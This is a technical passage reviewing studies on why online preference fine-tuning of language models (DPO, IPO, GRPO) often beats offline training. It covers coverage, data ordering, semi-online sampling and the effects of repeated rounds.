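Two studies from 2024 found that online training often works better, but cast doubt on coverage as the only reason. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied how likely the reference policy was to produce the best responses. When the reward favored very short responses, which the reference policy rarely produced, sampling more often from the current policy sped up learning and increased the reward. When the reward favored responses of typical length, sampling frequency hardly mattered.

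This agrees with the theory, since a policy that stays near its starting point needs little new coverage. But frequent sampling also helped in a toy problem with sequences of ten tokens, where the learner knew the reward exactly. Better data had no reward error to correct, so the advantage came from optimization.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested coverage more directly. They trained T5 models of 770 million parameters with the IPO loss on four datasets and used a larger preference model as the standard for true quality. Online training relied on a preference model fitted to the same comparisons used in offline training. Online training reached higher peak quality on all four datasets and generally higher quality at the same KL divergence, even though they tuned settings only for the offline runs.

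They then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained offline on the result. The shuffled data covered the same responses as the online run, but training on it closed most of the gap on only one of the four datasets. Light shuffling did little harm. The order of the data therefore mattered as well as its coverage, and theorems about the minimizer of a loss on a whole dataset do not account for order.

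In another test, both responses in each pair came from well-trained online policies, but offline training on these better responses barely improved the starting model. Tang and colleagues suggest that the theory failed because real data lack full support. The IPO results described earlier make this plausible because, if the data rarely contain the reference policy's usual responses, the loss hardly constrains how often the trained policy gives them.

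In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) removed more of the differences between online and offline training. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings for both. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons picked the best and worst. Online training clearly outperformed offline training, even though it used no new human labels.

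This result is puzzling because a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Swamy and colleagues argue that coverage and regularization explain only part of the gap. An online round improved a DPO policy even when all the original comparisons came from the supervised fine-tuned model. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimization easier.

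They favor a different explanation, that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, training would first learn a simple reward and then search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Two findings are consistent with this: separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did, and reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as larger ones. The explanation is hard to test directly because nobody knows how to restrict offline training to the same set of policies.

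Later experiments tested how fresh the samples need to be. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and on ordinary chat requests, where a reward model scored the responses. Even the offline runs used the starting model's own responses. The table also includes GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

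| Training | When the model wrote new responses | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Once, before training | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | With weights updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | With weights updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | With weights updated every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Semi-online training captured most of the gain in both tasks, and on Math500 an update every 100 steps was enough (58.9%). The theory of coverage improvement would predict this, since it requires new batches from better policies but not a new policy for every pair. The mathematics results are cleaner evidence because the checker's labels stay reliable as the model changes. In the chat task, responses grew longer during online training, partly because the reward model tends to score longer responses higher.

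However, online training also uses more distinct responses. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts and lasted up to 1,500 steps, about 47 passes through the prompts. Offline DPO reused the same responses on every pass, while online DPO used new ones, so the comparison does not separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of more samples.

Fresh responses did not improve coverage of other prompts. Online training on chat alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. In the mathematics runs, the model's next-token choices also became much less varied, so the two responses in a pair could eventually differ little.

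The experiments in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* have the same problem with sample counts. On Reddit summaries, a Pythia model kept improving over five rounds of on-policy DPO, while one trained for five passes over the first round's pairs peaked early and then declined. Both runs made the same number of passes, but the on-policy run used five times as many labels. The theorem predicts an advantage with the same number of labels, which this comparison does not test.

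For general chat, on-policy DPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%. A reward model supplied the labels, so these results do not show how well fresh human comparisons would work.

The paper also identifies a danger in repeated rounds when a method penalizes distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference. After $K$ ideal rounds, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$, as if the penalty had been $\beta/K$. In the original two-response example, three rounds would raise the probability of A from 65% to 99%. One such method, REBEL, peaked at 43.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a corrected version reached 44.1%. These differences are small but in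 the predicted direction.

Changing the loss may give the same gains without sampling from the current model. *Humanline* (Liu and Muennighoff, 2025) modifies the losses of DPO, GRPO and a related method to mimic how people misperceive probabilities. Trained on offline data from other policies, the modified methods matched their online counterparts and ran up to six times faster. If a different loss can close the gap, part of offline training's disadvantage comes from how it uses the data rather than from which responses the data contain.
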